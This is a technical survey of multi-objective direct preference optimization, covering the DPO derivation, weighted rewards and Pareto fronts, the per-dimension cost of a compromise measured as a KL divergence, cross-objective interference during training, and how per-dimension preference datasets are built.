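# Multi-objective direct preference optimization: training one policy on several preference dimensions, and what it costs each of them

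## Learning from one preference dataset and from several

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt, two responses and a label that marks one response as better. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning. It is still a standard tool, and *WildTrace* (2026) lists DPO, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as the three key techniques for refining a model after pre-training. Multi-objective DPO extends the method to responses that people judge on several qualities, or dimensions.

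Judgments on different dimensions can conflict. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of asking which three gases are most common in the Earth's atmosphere. Suppose one answer names only nitrogen and oxygen, while another names nitrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide. The first is accurate but incomplete. The second gives the required three gases, but the third should be argon. A labeller judging accuracy will prefer the first answer and a labeller judging completeness will prefer the second, and neither is mistaken. Training one model on both labels therefore gives it conflicting signals.

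### One dataset: from a reward to a policy

A language model can be treated as a policy $\pi$ that gives a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training, usually after supervised fine-tuning on good examples. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one on a given dimension.

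To learn from such labels one needs an assumption about where they come from. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, in which every response has a hidden numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and the chance that a labeller prefers one response is the sigmoid of the difference between the two rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

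When two responses have equal rewards, labellers prefer each one half the time. They prefer the better response 73% of the time when its reward is one unit higher, and 88% of the time when it is two units higher. These probabilities depend only on the gap between the rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them.

A policy that simply chased the highest reward would put all its probability on a few responses, possibly strange ones, since a learned reward is only trustworthy near the kind of text it came from. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

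$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The objective is then

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the number $\beta > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference probability of each response, multiplies it by the exponential of the reward over beta, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

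$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y')/\beta}.$$

The proof is short. Solve the formula for $r$ and put the result back into the objective. For a single prompt, any policy $\pi$ then scores

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r).$$

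The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and is zero only at $\pi = \pi_r$, the optimal policy. Any other policy's objective value is below the maximum by exactly beta times its KL divergence from $\pi_r$.

To see the effect of $\beta$ in the gas question, suppose that only the two answers exist, the reference policy gives each a probability of 50%, and the short answer earns one more unit of reward for accuracy. The best policy for accuracy then gives the short answer a probability of 73% at $\beta = 1$, 88% at $\beta = 0.5$, and almost 100% at $\beta = 0.1$. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, so in practice the penalty allows quite large shifts away from the reference policy.

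### The DPO loss

As a recipe for training, the formula for $\pi_r$ is not much use. The normalising term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could possibly write, which nobody can compute. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by reading the formula backwards, as a statement about the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

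The troublesome term depends on the prompt but not on the response. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only their difference. The term cancels:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right).$$

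What remains is a formula for the labels in terms of two policies, with no reward in it. Now replace the unknown $\pi_r$ by the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and choose its parameters $\theta$ to make the observed labels as likely as possible. Write $s_\theta(x,y)$ for $\beta \log (\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$, with both probabilities taken at response $y$ to prompt $x$. With $y_w$ for the preferred response, $y_l$ for the other and $\mathcal{D}$ for the dataset, the task is then to minimise the DPO loss:

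$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi_\theta; \mathcal{D}) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(x,\, y_w,\, y_l) \in \mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

This is ordinary binary classification. It needs no separate reward model and no new responses from the policy during training, only the log-probabilities of the stored responses under two models. $s_\theta$ serves as the reward, so people call it the implicit reward.

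Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, and the step is larger when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues tried raising and lowering the two probabilities without this weighting, the model's summaries degenerated into a single repeated word.

The derivation assumes that the policy can take any distribution, including $\pi_r$, but real networks have far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a small example in which DPO leaves the average reward lower than the untrained model's, even with unlimited clean data. The three possible responses have rewards 2, 3 and 1, and the policy's single parameter can raise the probability of the first only by lowering that of the second. Most of the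 comparisons are between the first and the third, so fitting them raises the probability of the first and lowers that of the second, which is the best response. The example is artificial, with its single parameter and lopsided data, but it shows that the match between DPO and the KL-penalised objective is guaranteed only for idealised policies.

### Several datasets, one reward each

Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, argue against asking labellers only which answer is better overall. Labellers who agree on which answer is more accurate, and on which is more complete, may still give opposite overall labels because they weigh the two dimensions differently. The dataset then mixes their different trade-offs without recording any of them. The results of Wu and colleagues are consistent with this. Their reward model for completeness alone predicted the label of a pair correctly 70.9%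 of the time, while the one for overall preference was correct 57.2% of the time, not far above chance.

The alternative is to use a separate dataset for each dimension, written $\mathcal{D}_1, \dots, \mathcal{D}_n$ in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Each dimension $k$ has its own reward $r_k$, and the Bradley-Terry model holds within each dataset separately. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this to DPO, where every dimension has its own winner and loser and hence its own loss. For the gas question, the two losses contain the same pair of answers in opposite order.

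*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) includes a demonstration with two dimensions in which policies trained by DPO on either dataset alone did not account for the other objective. Policies trained only on the pairs on which both datasets agree still missed much of the range of good trade-offs.

Nor is there a single reward that satisfies everyone. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, note that in general no one scoring function reproduces the orderings of all dimensions, and the gas question makes this plain, since no number can rank each answer above the other. Somebody has to decide how much each dimension counts. The usual way to write the decision down is a set of weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, non-negative and summing to one, which define the weighted reward

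$$r_w(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\, r_k(x,y).$$

From here the theory for one reward applies unchanged. The single-dimension optimum $\pi_k$ is the best policy for $r_k$ alone under the KL penalty. The weighted optimum $\pi_w$ is the best policy for the weighted reward under the same penalty, and it has the same form as before:

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r_w(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

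In the earlier example with two answers and $\beta = 0.5$, the short answer leads by one unit on accuracy. If the long one leads by two units on completeness, the single-dimension optimum for accuracy gives the short answer a probability of 88%, and the one for completeness gives the long answer 98%. With equal weights, the long answer leads by half a unit, and the weighted optimum gives it 73%. The two answers become equally likely only when accuracy has a weight of two thirds. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labellers agree more consistently when the reward gap is larger, so at equal weights the dimension with more consistent labels has more influence on the policy.

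The example exaggerates the conflict by allowing only two answers. A real model can also write "nitrogen, oxygen and argon", which does well on both dimensions. Two datasets may disagree about a pair of responses even when a third response satisfies both.

To compare policies on several dimensions, give each policy a score per dimension. Zhong and colleagues use the KL-penalised objective itself:

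$$J_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r_k(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

One policy dominates another if it scores at least as well on every dimension and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it, and the scores of all such policies make up the Pareto front. At any point on the front, no dimension can improve without another getting worse.

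Because the weights sum to one, $\sum_k w_k J_k(\pi)$ is the KL-penalised objective for the weighted reward, so the weighted optimum maximises it. If all weights are positive, the weighted optimum lies on the Pareto front, since any policy that dominated it would have a higher weighted sum. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) score policies on reward without the penalty, and in *Which Preferences to Train On?* they caution that a dimension with zero weight might be improved without lowering the others. This cannot happen when each score includes the KL penalty, because the weighted optimum is unique.

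Conversely, Zhong and colleagues prove that sweeping over all the weights recovers the entire front if the policy can represent every distribution over responses and training reaches the maximum for each weighting. Neither condition holds exactly for a real network. Because the true front is unknown in applications, *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) defines it relative to what a given training procedure can reach. An experimental "Pareto front" is therefore a curve through the best policies obtained in training.

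### The earlier route: reward models and reinforcement learning

Before multi-objective versions of DPO, developers trained one reward model per dimension, then used reinforcement learning to maximise the weighted sum of the learned rewards minus the KL penalty. This is called multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback. Rame and colleagues used it on news summaries, with one reward for completeness and one for factuality.

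Wu and colleagues used three rewards, for relevance, factuality and completeness, and found that the results were sensitive to their weights. They doubled the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 and kept the other two fixed. By the reward models' scoring, the share of relevant text rose from 0.425 to 0.637, but the share of factually correct sentences fell from 0.860 to 0.760 and the completeness score fell from 0.241 to −0.231. The average answer also became about a third shorter. Factuality and completeness fell together, although they conflict in the gas question. Which dimensions conflict depends on the task and the data, and is hard to guess from their names.

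The main drawback of this route is that every new set of weights needs its own reinforcement learning run and its own copy of the model. Rame and colleagues warn that small changes in the weights may change the solution considerably, so a coarse grid of weightings is not enough. Zhou and colleagues add that reinforcement learning is unstable, especially when rewards conflict. Their method, MODPO, aims at the same weighted optimum. It trains on one dataset with a modified DPO loss that includes the other dimensions as a margin reward.

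The older approach is still in use. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) describes a weighted sum of rewards as a standard approach in reinforcement learning with several objectives. *GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately to preserve the differences between them, and reports better results than the common method on tool use, mathematics and coding.

Whichever route developers take, their policy can fall short of the optimum for a single dimension for three separate reasons. First, the weighted optimum can score lower on that dimension than the dimension's own optimum, and this gap would remain even if every reward were known perfectly. Second, developers learn the rewards from a limited number of labelled pairs, and the resulting estimation errors can widen the gap. Third, the optimiser may stop early, or the network may be unable to represent the policy that the data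 call for.

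## What a compromise costs each dimension when data are unlimited

With unlimited preference pairs for every dimension, developers could recover each reward exactly under the Bradley-Terry model, apart from a constant for each prompt that does not affect the optimal policies. Even if the policy can also represent any distribution and training always finds the optimum, the weighted optimum will usually score lower on each dimension than the policy optimized for that dimension alone. The compromise cost for a dimension is the difference between these two scores.

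### The cost as a KL divergence

The earlier proof for a single reward showed that any policy falls short of the maximum by beta times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. With $r_k$ as the reward and $\pi_k$ as the optimum, the same identity holds for each dimension:

$$J_k(\pi_k) - J_k(\pi) = \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k).$$

With many prompts, both sides become averages over prompts.

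The identity is well established. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives it for training reasoning models. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) follows a derivation by Korbak and colleagues and uses the identity to justify comparing reinforcement learning methods by their KL-penalised score, because a higher score always means a smaller divergence from the optimal policy. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) applies it to policies trained on imperfectly learned rewards.

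Here the policy of interest is the weighted optimum $\pi_w$. Its shortfall on dimension $k$ is the compromise cost:

$$C_k(w) = \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_w \,\|\, \pi_k) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_w}\big[r_w(x,y) - r_k(x,y)\big] + \beta \log \frac{Z_k(x)}{Z_w(x)}.$$

The second form, which is easier to calculate, comes from substituting the closed forms of the two policies, with their normalising terms $Z_w$ and $Z_k$. The divergence is an average over responses sampled from the weighted optimum, so the shortfall is large when that policy often produces responses that the single-dimension optimum would rarely produce. Since $\pi_w$ maximises the weighted sum of the scores, no other policy has a lower weighted average of the shortfalls.

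### Three answers to one question

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The short one is accurate but leaves things out, the balanced one is fairly accurate and fairly complete, and the long one covers everything but contains errors. In that order, their accuracy rewards are 2, 1.5 and 0, and their completeness rewards are 0, 1.5 and 2. The reference policy gives each answer a probability of one third, and $\beta = 1$.

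The accuracy optimum gives the three answers probabilities of about 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. With equal weights, the weighted rewards are 1, 1.5 and 1, and the weighted optimum gives the answers probabilities of about 0.27, 0.45 and 0.27. The KL divergence from the weighted optimum to the accuracy optimum is about 0.26. At $\beta = 1$, this equals the compromise cost on accuracy. By symmetry, completeness loses the same amount.

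Other weights and other values of $\beta$ give these results:

| Weight on accuracy | $\beta$ | Short / balanced / long | Cost on accuracy | Cost on completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.27 / 0.45 / 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.42 / 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.57 / 0.35 / 0.08 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.33 / 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.21 / 0.58 / 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
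| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 / 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When weight moves towards accuracy, completeness loses more than accuracy gains. Raising the weight on accuracy from 0.5 to 0.75 gains 0.20 for accuracy and loses 0.33 for completeness. Raising it from 0.75 to 1 gains only another 0.06 for accuracy and loses another 0.40 for completeness.

When $\beta$ is very large, the penalty keeps every policy near the reference, so both the possible gain and the possible loss are small. As $\beta$ shrinks, the weighted optimum concentrates on the balanced answer and the accuracy optimum on the short one. The cost then approaches 0.5, the difference between the two answers' accuracy rewards. The KL divergence keeps growing (it is about 5 at $\beta = 0.1$), but the cost stays finite because the divergence is multiplied by $\beta$.

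The compromise cost of 0.26 is the loss in expected accuracy reward minus the reduction in penalty. The equal-weights policy has an expected accuracy reward of 1.23, compared with 1.67 for the accuracy optimum, a loss of 0.44. It also stays closer to the reference, which reduces its penalty by 0.18. For a developer who cares only about the reward, the loss is therefore 0.44 rather than 0.26. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) similarly warns that when the penalty is strong, a learning algorithm's near-optimal performance on the penalised objective doesn't guarantee near-optimal performance on reward alone.

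Kang proposes a different measure for systems that always return the response with the highest reward. By that measure, the equal-weights compromise loses 0.5 on accuracy for every $\beta$, because the balanced answer has the highest weighted reward.

### When the cost vanishes

The cost on dimension $k$ is zero only if $\pi_w$ and $\pi_k$ are the same policy. This requires the weighted reward and the reward for $k$ to differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, not on the response. If there are two dimensions and both have positive weight, their two rewards must also differ only by such an amount.

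Dimensions can lose from a compromise even when they rank the answers identically. Suppose that completeness ranked the three answers as accuracy does, but with rewards of 4, 3 and 0, twice those for accuracy. At equal weights and $\beta = 1$, each dimension would still lose about 0.02, because the weighted optimum is further from the reference than the accuracy optimum and closer to it than the completeness optimum. This kind of loss disappears as $\beta$ goes to zero, since all three policies then converge on the same answer.

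A compromise can also do worse on each dimension when the dimensions are unrelated. Suppose an answer can be accurate or not and complete or not, the reference policy makes all four combinations equally likely, and each quality adds two units of reward. At $\beta = 1$, the accuracy optimum is accurate 88% of the time. The equal-weights optimum is accurate 73% of the time and complete 73% of the time, and its reward minus the KL penalty is 0.19 below the best achievable on each dimension. For accuracy, about 0.08 of this shortfall arises because averaging halves the accuracy reward. The other 0.11 is the KL penalty for shifting towards complete answers, which does not improve accuracy.

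Halving $\beta$ would bring both figures back to 88%, but it would also move the policy further from the reference. Lee and colleagues derive the general version for a single policy that serves many weightings but is not conditioned on the one the user requested. If the weightings are symmetric across all $M$ dimensions, $\beta$ must be $M$ times smaller for each reward to have as much influence as it would in a policy of its own. They report gains from this scaling, but they also let those policies drift further from the reference, which may account for part of the gains. Some of the apparent conflict between dimensions may therefore come from averaging the rewards without reducing $\beta$.

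### Which way each dimension moves during training

The compromise cost compares two finished policies. During training, a developer may also want to know whether the next step will raise or lower a given dimension. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) gives a covariance rule for predicting this.

Let $p$ be the current policy, and let a small training step multiply the probability of each response by $e^{\eta r_w}$ before rescaling, where $\eta$ is the step size. For small $\eta$ the new probability is roughly $p(y)$ times $1 + \eta\,(r_w(y) - \mathbb{E}_p[r_w])$. Responses with an above-average weighted reward gain probability and the others lose it. Multiplying by $r_k$ and summing over responses gives the change in the expected reward for dimension $k$:

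$$\mathbb{E}_{p^+}[r_k] - \mathbb{E}_{p}[r_k] = \eta\, \mathrm{Cov}_{p}(r_k, r_w) + O(\eta^2).$$

Here $p^+$ is the policy after the step, and with many prompts the covariance is an average over them. A dimension improves if the responses with a high weighted reward also tend to do well on that dimension, and it falls if they tend to do badly. The weighted reward is a sum, so the covariance splits into parts:

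$$\mathrm{Cov}_p(r_k, r_w) = w_k \mathrm{Var}_p(r_k) + \sum_{j \neq k} w_j\, \mathrm{Cov}_p(r_k, r_j).$$

The first part is never negative. A dimension falls when its negative covariance with the others, multiplied by their weights, outweighs its own contribution.

In the example with three answers, each reward has a variance of 0.72 under the reference policy, and the covariance between the two is −0.61. At equal weights, both dimensions therefore improve at first, but slowly. If accuracy has more than 54% of the weight, completeness falls from the first step.

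The sign can change later, because the covariance depends on the current policy's responses. Lowering $\beta$ has the same effect here as taking more steps in the same direction. With a weight of 60% on accuracy, the expected completeness reward is 1.17 under the reference policy, drops to 1.11 at $\beta = 1$, and rises to 1.43 at $\beta = 0.1$. Completeness falls at first because the long answer loses probability, then recovers as the balanced answer displaces the short one as well. Lu and Jiang point out that a dimension can also improve early in training and get worse afterwards.

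They also work through a case with only two answers, one good and one bad for a given dimension, where the bad one has the higher weighted reward. Each step adds $\eta$ times the gap in weighted reward to the log-odds of the bad answer, so the expected reward on that dimension falls at every step. In the gas question from earlier, the long answer is less accurate, but at equal weights its weighted reward is half a unit higher. With $\eta = 1$, its probability rises from 50% to 62% after one step, 73% after two and 99% after ten.

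If $q$ is the probability of the long answer, the covariance between accuracy and the weighted reward is $-0.5\,q(1-q)$. It is always negative but approaches zero as $q$ approaches 1, so a covariance near zero can mean that almost all the accuracy that could be lost is already gone. In this example $q$ keeps rising because each step penalises distance from the current policy. If the penalty were tied to the original reference, with $\beta = 0.5$, $q$ would stop at 73%.

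### Interference in experiments

Training can improve some objectives while making others worse, which Lu and Jiang call cross-objective interference. They looked for it in nine language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using nine established ways of combining objectives. They trained the models with reinforcement learning, so their results apply only indirectly to DPO.

The main test used mathematics problems with rewards for a correct final answer, a clear step-by-step layout, and conciseness. A run counted as showing interference if one objective fell from its peak by more than 15% of its range, and by more than the noise, while another improved. Interference appeared in 19 of 30 runs, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. Eighteen of the 19 used one of two small Qwen2.5 models.

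To check that the other objectives were responsible, they trained one of these models on accuracy alone. It ended at 53.5% correct, compared with 35.9% when trained on all three rewards with equal weights. Accuracy fell 5.9 percentage points from its peak when the model was trained on accuracy alone and 14.1 points when it was trained on all three rewards. Responses averaged 505 tokens in the first version and 113 in the second, so the second had probably stopped writing out enough of its reasoning. Both versions were still far better than the untrained model, which got 2% right.

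Other tasks showed similar effects. In a programming task, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 56.5% to 42.4% as the programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19. In summarisation, a measure of coverage fell from 0.241 to 0.054 as summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4.

These losses don't cleanly measure the effect of the compromise, because they leave out the KL penalty and partly reflect imperfect training. The conciseness reward is also unusual. A response earns it by being shorter than the average of all responses so far in training, so the standard gets stricter as responses get shorter. A fixed length target might have done less harm.

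The covariance rule explained some of the declines. In an instruction-following task, the helpfulness reward (in effect a word count, capped at 150) had a negative covariance with the weighted reward on about 42% of training prompts, a far larger share than for the other objectives. Helpfulness ended 0.04 below its starting value, while the score for following the stated constraints rose by 0.19. But the rule did not explain the collapse in summary coverage, whose covariance was negative on only 2% of prompts, or the fall from its peak in mathematical accuracy, whose covariance was almost never negative.

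Lu and Jiang attribute the misses to the rule covering only a single step. Another likely reason is that the rule treats the policy as a free distribution. In a network, the same parameters affect many responses, so a step that raises the probability of one good answer can change the probabilities of others in ways the covariance doesn't capture.

The differences between models are harder to explain. With the same training, Qwen3-8B improved on all three objectives, and its accuracy rose from 31% to 80%. In Lu and Jiang's theory, training can stall near solutions that favour the easy objectives, especially when a model gives little probability to the best response. They concede that checking the theory's conditions on a real language model would take far too much computation.

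They also tried raising the weight of any objective whose covariance fell below a target. In the most aggressive setting for mathematics, accuracy ended up with 74% of the total weight. Final accuracy rose from 35.8% to 43.5%, but the conciseness score fell from 0.96 to 0.86.

### When the weights turn out to be wrong

So far the weights have been taken as given. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, asks what happens when developers train for one weighting and users turn out to want another. He calls the resulting loss a "capability tax".

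The theorem concerns a single prompt with a finite number of possible responses. Training uses weights $w$, but with some probability the user has different weights $w'$. Each weighting has a single best response, and the two responses differ. The theorem compares the trained policy with an ideal system that keeps the untrained model, learns the user's weights and selects the best response for them. For a small enough $\beta$, the ideal system has a strictly higher expected reward. This holds because, as $\beta$ goes to zero, the trained policy puts all its probability on the best response for $w$, which by assumption is worse under $w'$ than the best response for $w'$.

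In the example with three answers, a policy trained with equal weights and a tiny $\beta$ always gives the balanced answer. A user who cares only about accuracy gets a reward of 1.5 when 2 was available, so the tax is 0.5. This equals the limit of the compromise cost as $\beta$ goes to 0. At larger values of $\beta$ the two measures differ, because the compromise cost compares the policy with another policy under the same penalty, while Gans compares it with the best single response and no penalty.

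The comparison is demanding because, under its assumptions, the ideal system wins at any value of $\beta$. A policy with a KL penalty always leaves some probability on inferior responses, so even the accuracy optimum at $\beta = 1$ has an expected accuracy reward of 1.67 out of a possible 2. This randomness disappears in the limit of small $\beta$, but the gap between the compromise and the ideal system remains.

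The ideal system also needs exact rewards and a search over every response the model could give. Gans accepts that training the preferences into the model can be better when time or computing power allows only a few samples per prompt.

Gans suggests a larger $\beta$ as a hedge against uncertain weights. Whether it helps depends on which answer the policy would favor with a small $\beta$. If training uses completeness alone, a tiny $\beta$ leaves the accuracy-minded user with the long answer and a gap of 2, while $\beta = 1$ reduces the gap to 1.32. If training uses equal weights, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 widens the gap from about 0.5 to 0.77, because the balanced answer suits this user better than a random mixture does.

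### Which compromises the weights can reach

A developer who can choose any weights might expect to be able to reach any point on the Pareto front. For policies that can take any distribution this is true, and the reason is geometric. Take two policies and build a third that uses the first with probability $t$ and the second otherwise. Its expected reward on each dimension is the corresponding average of the two expected rewards. Its KL divergence from the reference is at most the average of the two divergences, because KL divergence is convex. The mixture therefore scores at least as well as the average on every dimension:

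$$J_k\big(t\pi + (1-t)\pi'\big) \geq t\,J_k(\pi) + (1-t)\,J_k(\pi').$$

The scores of every possible policy can be plotted with one axis for each dimension, along with every point that is worse than one of these on some or all dimensions and better on none. The inequality implies that these points form a convex region, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Every point on the edge of a convex region has a flat surface through it that leaves the whole region on one side. At a point on the Pareto front, the outward direction perpendicular to this surface has no negative component, because the region extends downwards without limit on every axis. Dividing the components by their sum gives a set of weights, and the policy at that point maximises the weighted sum of the scores. Only one policy maximises that sum, so the policy is the weighted optimum for those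 weights. Zhong and colleagues' theorem about recovering the entire front relies on the same convexity.

In the example at $\beta = 1$, the accuracy optimum scores 1.46 on accuracy and the completeness optimum scores 0.46 on accuracy, an average of 0.96. An equal mixture of the two policies scores higher, 1.17 on each dimension, because mixing brings the policy closer to the reference. The weighted optimum scores 1.20 on each.

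Without the KL penalty, the region is still convex but has flat sides. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves this for reinforcement learning with randomised policies and concludes that weighted sums can still find every point on the front. However, *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that a corner of the region always attains the weighted maximum, and that the points between corners are mixtures. In the example, any weight on accuracy between 0.25 and 0.75 selects the balanced answer, and a higher weight selects the short answer. At exactly 0.75, the two answers and every mixture of them tie, so the weights alone can't single out a particular mixture. With the KL penalty, each weighting has a unique optimum.

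The argument relies on mixtures, so it fails for a single network, which generally cannot reproduce the average of two networks' output distributions. The region of achievable scores can then be non-convex. Suppose a network could reach only three pairs of scores: (2, 0), (0.9, 0.9) and (0, 2). The middle pair is Pareto optimal, since neither of the others dominates it. But no weighting selects it, because with weights that sum to 1 its weighted sum is always 0.9, while the better of the other two always reaches at least 1. Lee and colleagues call the points that positive weights can select "supported", and describe the assumption that a single network can represent all mixtures as an idealisation.

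Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, prove that such dents occur in two-layer linear networks that make predictions for several tasks at once. If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the network can do its best on all of them at once, so there is no trade-off. If it has fewer, the achievable region consists of several intersecting surfaces, and a balanced solution can lie in a valley where they meet.

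They then trained a network with a single shared unit to predict the forces in three parts of a robot arm, using 100,000 random weightings of the tasks. The solutions clustered around the extremes that favour one or two tasks and left much of the middle of the front empty. Two methods that search for a direction that improves all tasks found balanced solutions there.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to language models, because the proofs cover only linear networks with squared errors, and only the narrowest and widest shared layers for which a trade-off exists. Zhong and colleagues obtained smooth, convex fronts for helpfulness and harmlessness with 7-billion-parameter Llama models, but this is weak evidence that the full fronts are convex, because training on weighted sums tends to find the convex part of a front even when the front has dents. In their DPO runs, they made a more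 useful comparison with a rule that favours the worst-served dimension and can in principle find policies in the dents. They measured how large a region of outcomes each set of policies matched or beat. The weighted sums covered slightly more, 0.322 against 0.317 with one model and 0.337 against 0.334 with another, so weighted sums don't seem to have missed much in these runs.

Hu and colleagues suggest bridging any dent by training two networks and choosing between them at random for each input. On average, this achieves any desired mixture of the two networks' results. For a language model, it means keeping two sets of parameters, and each user still receives an answer from one model or the other. In the example with three answers, tossing a coin between the two single-dimension optima gives the balanced answer 35% of the time, compared with 45% for the weighted optimum.

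## Preparing a preference dataset for each dimension

The calculations so far took each reward and its scale as given. In practice, developers learn both from labelled pairs, so how they prepare the data affects what each weight means.

### Which dimensions to label, and on which pairs

Labellers may be more consistent when they judge two dimensions separately than when they give one combined label, which is one reason to separate them. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) found agreement of 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when labellers judged them separately, against 61.65% for a combined label.

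Separating dimensions gains less when they rise and fall together. Factuality and completeness conflict in the gas question, but a model that answers from a source passage can improve both by copying the passage. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues replaced completeness with overall preference in one of their three-objective experiments.

Very narrow dimensions can also overlap. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) sorts harmful answers into 19 categories and reports a correlation of 0.55 between economic crime and white-collar crime. If two of three equally weighted dimensions measure nearly the same quality, that quality gets about two thirds of the total weight.

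The next choice is whether to label every pair on every dimension, as Dai and colleagues did. In their example, a user asks how to become a serial killer, and the answer that complies is labeled more helpful while the refusal is labeled more harmless.

Developers can instead collect a separate set of pairs for each dimension. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) uses Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which has one part for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Separate sets let developers choose prompts that suit each dimension. In *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency* (Xu, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on safety prompts alone gave answers that beat the starting model's on helpfulness 62% of the time, compared with 77% when general-purpose prompts were added. But no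 pair has labels on both dimensions, so developers need a reward model to supply the missing label before they can look for conflicts.

### Four datasets and their labels

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) collected 361,903 pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The prompts are questions designed to provoke harmful answers, and the responses were generated by Alpaca-7B, a small language model. More than 70 crowdworkers first checked each response against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the responses to each prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The harmlessness ranking had to place safe responses above harmful ones. Crowdworkers agreed 62.39% of the time on helpfulness and 60.91% on harmlessness, where random guessing would give 50%.

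Wu and colleagues built QA-Feedback, a question-answering dataset, for the experiments described earlier. Annotators chose the better of two answers overall. They also marked irrelevant or repetitive passages, false or unverifiable statements, and places where information was missing. Only the overall choice is a preference label that DPO can use directly. The marked errors are training data for reward models of relevance, factuality and completeness.

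The Reddit summaries dataset pairs each post with two summaries and a human label for the better one. The label reflects quality, which combines coherence, accuracy and coverage. Chen and colleagues added conciseness as a second dimension without human annotation, by labelling the shorter summary as the winner.

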